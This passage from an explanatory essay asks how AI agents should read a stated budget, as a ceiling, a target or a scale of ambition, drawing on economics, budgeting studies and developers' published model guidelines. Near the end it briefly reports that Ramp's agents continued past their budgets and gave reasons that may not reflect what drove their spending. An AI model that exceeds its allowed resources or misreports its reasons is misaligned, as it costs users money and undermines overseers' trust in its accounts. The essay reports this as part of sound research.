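All three readings can be right, and a formula helps show when. Let V(s) be the value to the person of the result after the agent spends s units, and let c be the value to the person of each unit left over. The best amount to spend is the s, up to the budget B, that maximizes V(s) − c × s.

Suppose V(s) = k × ln(s), so that every doubling of effort adds the same value. The best amount to spend is then k ÷ c, or the whole budget if that is smaller. With k = 40 and c = 2, the agent should spend 20 units whether its budget is 40 or 160, as on the ceiling reading. If leftover units are worthless to the person, c is 0 and the agent should spend everything, as on the target reading. If a budget of 160 is a sign that the person values thoroughness twice as much, k becomes 80 and the best amount rises to 40, as on the scale reading. The readings therefore differ on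 what leftover units are worth to the person and whether the size of the budget is evidence of how much the person values thoroughness.

Ordinary uses of money support reading a budget as a ceiling. Someone who authorizes $4,000 for a trip and gets a suitable one for $2,500 has $1,500 left for other things. People also set limits high in case a job costs more than usual. If the cost of the same job commonly varies by a factor of two from run to run, anyone who wants it finished has to allow for an expensive run. An agent that always used the whole allowance would make every run expensive. The weakness of this reading is that it provides no stopping point for open-ended tasks. These don't require a fixed amount of work, so an agent told only not to exceed eight hours still has to decide how much is enough.

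The target reading suits resources that expire. A person who has rented a computer until Friday evening gets nothing back if the agent stops on Thursday, and someone entering a competition may want the agent to work on the entry until the deadline. But even when c = 0, spending everything is justified only while more work keeps improving the result. When Bai and colleagues ranked a model's four runs on the same task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The extra effort may still have helped, since a run that goes wrong early will both cost more and fail more often. But the findings do mean that high spending is a poor substitute for checking whether the work is still improving.

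The case for the scale reading is that the budget may be the only part of a short request that indicates how ambitious the work should be. A caterer will plan a different menu for a party of twenty on $500 than on $5,000, even if the client says nothing about the food.

The scale reading also has a drawback that appears only over time. If agents treat generous budgets as requests for more work, people who merely wanted a margin will pay for work they didn't ask for. They will learn to state smaller budgets, and a small budget will then no longer indicate that someone wants only a little work. A large budget becomes weaker evidence of how much is wanted as the invented probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, move closer together, and it is no evidence if they become equal.

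### Stopping when the result is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a different account of when people stop searching. He argued that people rarely have the information or time to compare every option. They can instead set an aspiration level, the boundary between a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory result, and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. Simon expected people to raise the level when they find good options easily and lower it when they don't.

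An agent's aspiration level determines when a result is good enough, while its budget limits how long it can search for one. When a question has a single answer, the task sets the aspiration level, because a correct answer can't be improved. This may be why the search agents and the mathematics models responded so little to surplus budgets. On an open-ended task, the agent has to set the level itself, and a stated budget is one of the few clues to how much is wanted.

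A larger budget can therefore raise spending in two ways. It can let an agent reach the aspiration level it already had, or it can raise that level. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft reaches a score of 60 after 20 units of work and 70 after 50, and has a budget of 80 in one run and 160 in another. Either budget is enough to reach 70. If the agent stops at 60 both times, the budget hasn't changed its aspiration level. If it stops at 60 with the smaller budget and 70 with the larger, the budget has probably raised the level.

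Claude Opus 5.5 behaved more like the second case when it had more hours for aircraft design. It used only part of every allowance, but it worked longer and scored higher as the allowance grew. The increases in spending on EcoAgent-Bench's cheap tasks are harder to explain this way. Each of those questions had one correct answer, so a model with a higher aspiration could only have been aiming for more confidence in its answer.

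People who want a particular amount of work can say so directly, for example by asking for a report that covers five competitors or a program that passes a given set of tests, so the agent has less to infer from the budget. A clearer request may also save money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* compared several ways of specifying coding tasks and found that careful specification could substantially improve token use on some tasks.

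### How budgets affect people's spending

People don't treat budgets only as ceilings either. Larson and Hamilton (2012), in *When Budgeting Backfires*, studied shoppers choosing among products that differed in price and quality. Drawing attention to a price limit before the shoppers compared the products made them more likely to prefer an expensive, high-quality one. Larson and Hamilton suggest that the limit leads people to consider price and quality separately, so that once a product falls within the limit, its price seems settled and its quality matters more.

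Gemini 2.5 Pro was more willing to buy deep research once its budget could cover the price. This looks similar, but it could have happened without any change in how the model weighed cost against quality.

Organizations come closer to treating a budget as a target. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) examined purchasing by the US federal government, where agencies generally lose money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and IT projects from that week received substantially lower quality ratings.

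The officials' reason for using up the money in that study had little to do with what the word "budget" means. An agent loses nothing by leaving tokens unused unless its training penalized that, as Aggarwal and Welleck's exact formula did. When an agent uses its whole budget, researchers should therefore consider whether its training gave it an incentive to do so, as well as how it interpreted the prompt.

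### Developers' general rules

Two AI companies have published general descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both bear on how much a model should do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) requires an agent to act within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (including time and money spent) are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work.

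The document suggests keeping a structured record of the scope, including a latest time and a maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without giving a budget. The assistant proposes $4,000 as "total budget authority", along with dates, a hotel area and a deadline, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. The budget starts as the model's estimate of what the user would accept and takes effect once the user agrees.

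These rules fit the ceiling reading best. The cost field is a maximum, and the agent should keep its actions in proportion to the objective. OpenAI lists direct purchases among the side effects an agent should minimize, and adds that even generating tokens may use the user's time and money. If more spending or a wider scope would greatly improve the result, the agent should tell the user and get approval before going ahead.

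The same document leaves some room for the scale reading. It tells the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the size of a budget is part of that context. It also says that when the preferred trade-off between side effects, cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should clarify it if practical and otherwise make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases. In the invented example, asking the user would be most useful in the uncertain case, where the probability is 0.38, and a direct answer would be much better evidence than the budget.

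OpenAI has since revised the document. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, the October 29, 2026 version reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changes the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. The details above about maximum costs and token use describe the 2025 rules and may be out of date.

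Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* favors good judgement over strict rules in most situations. It says a helpful model should care about people's deeper interests and intentions, and it distinguishes this from "naive instruction-following". A model taking this approach would have to work out why a person stated a budget, since one person might mean it as a limit and another as an indication of the task's scope.

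Anthropic acknowledges in general terms that judgement can adapt to new situations but is less predictable than a rule and harder to check. Its constitution says that clear rules make the most sense when mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. Irreversibly spending someone's money is arguably such a case, while writing a slightly longer report is not. A developer could therefore, without contradiction, want a firm limit on purchases but let the model judge how to use a token budget.

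OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are useful as standards for judging the experiments, but they are not evidence of what a particular model does. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent may leave a large budget mostly unspent on a simple question, but it probably should not buy a costly tool when a cheap search could answer the question.

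### What spending cannot reveal

Even a perfectly controlled experiment shows only what an agent does, which depends on both what it infers and how it weighs the possible mistakes. In the invented example, suppose that doing a thorough job for someone who wanted a quick one loses 1 unit of value, and so does doing a quick job for someone who wanted a thorough one. The thorough job is then the better choice whenever the probability that the person wants it is above 0.5. An agent would do the quick job when the budget is a default, where that probability is 0.30, and the thorough job when the person chose a large budget, where it is 0.72.

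Now suppose that an inadequate result is three times as bad as a wasteful one. The thorough job is then the better choice when the probability that it is wanted is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. An agent with these priorities does the thorough job at both 0.30 and 0.72. Because it spends the same in both cases, an observer would conclude that it ignored the large budget, although it drew the same inference as before.

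An agent can also spend more when given a larger budget without inferring what anyone wants. In the text that models learn from, large budgets probably appear alongside long reports and ambitious plans. A model could reproduce that association and spend the same amount at each budget as an agent that had estimated what the person wanted.

An experiment could separate these possibilities better by changing the source of the number while keeping its size fixed. One group of agents could read "I have set aside 160 searches for this question", and another could read "Every account comes with 160 searches per question". Agents that treat the budget as evidence of how much work is wanted should do more in the first group than in the second, while agents that respond only to the size of the number should do the same amount in both. None of the experiments described above included this comparison.

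A difference between the groups still wouldn't be conclusive, because a phrase such as "set aside" may appear alongside more elaborate work in the training text. Researchers could try many wordings and unfamiliar units. They could also ask the agent, before it starts, how large a result it thinks the person wants. Its answer would be useful but might not describe what controls its spending. The reasons that Ramp's agents gave for continuing past their budget may not have described what controlled theirs either.

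An agent may infer from its budget how much work people want, or it may have learned only that large numbers go with long work. The difference matters more when the budget takes an unfamiliar form, such as a shared allowance for a whole department or a grant that expires in June. An agent that makes the inference could adjust to the new arrangement, while one that relies on the association might spend the department's allowance on the first request. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict next month's bill.
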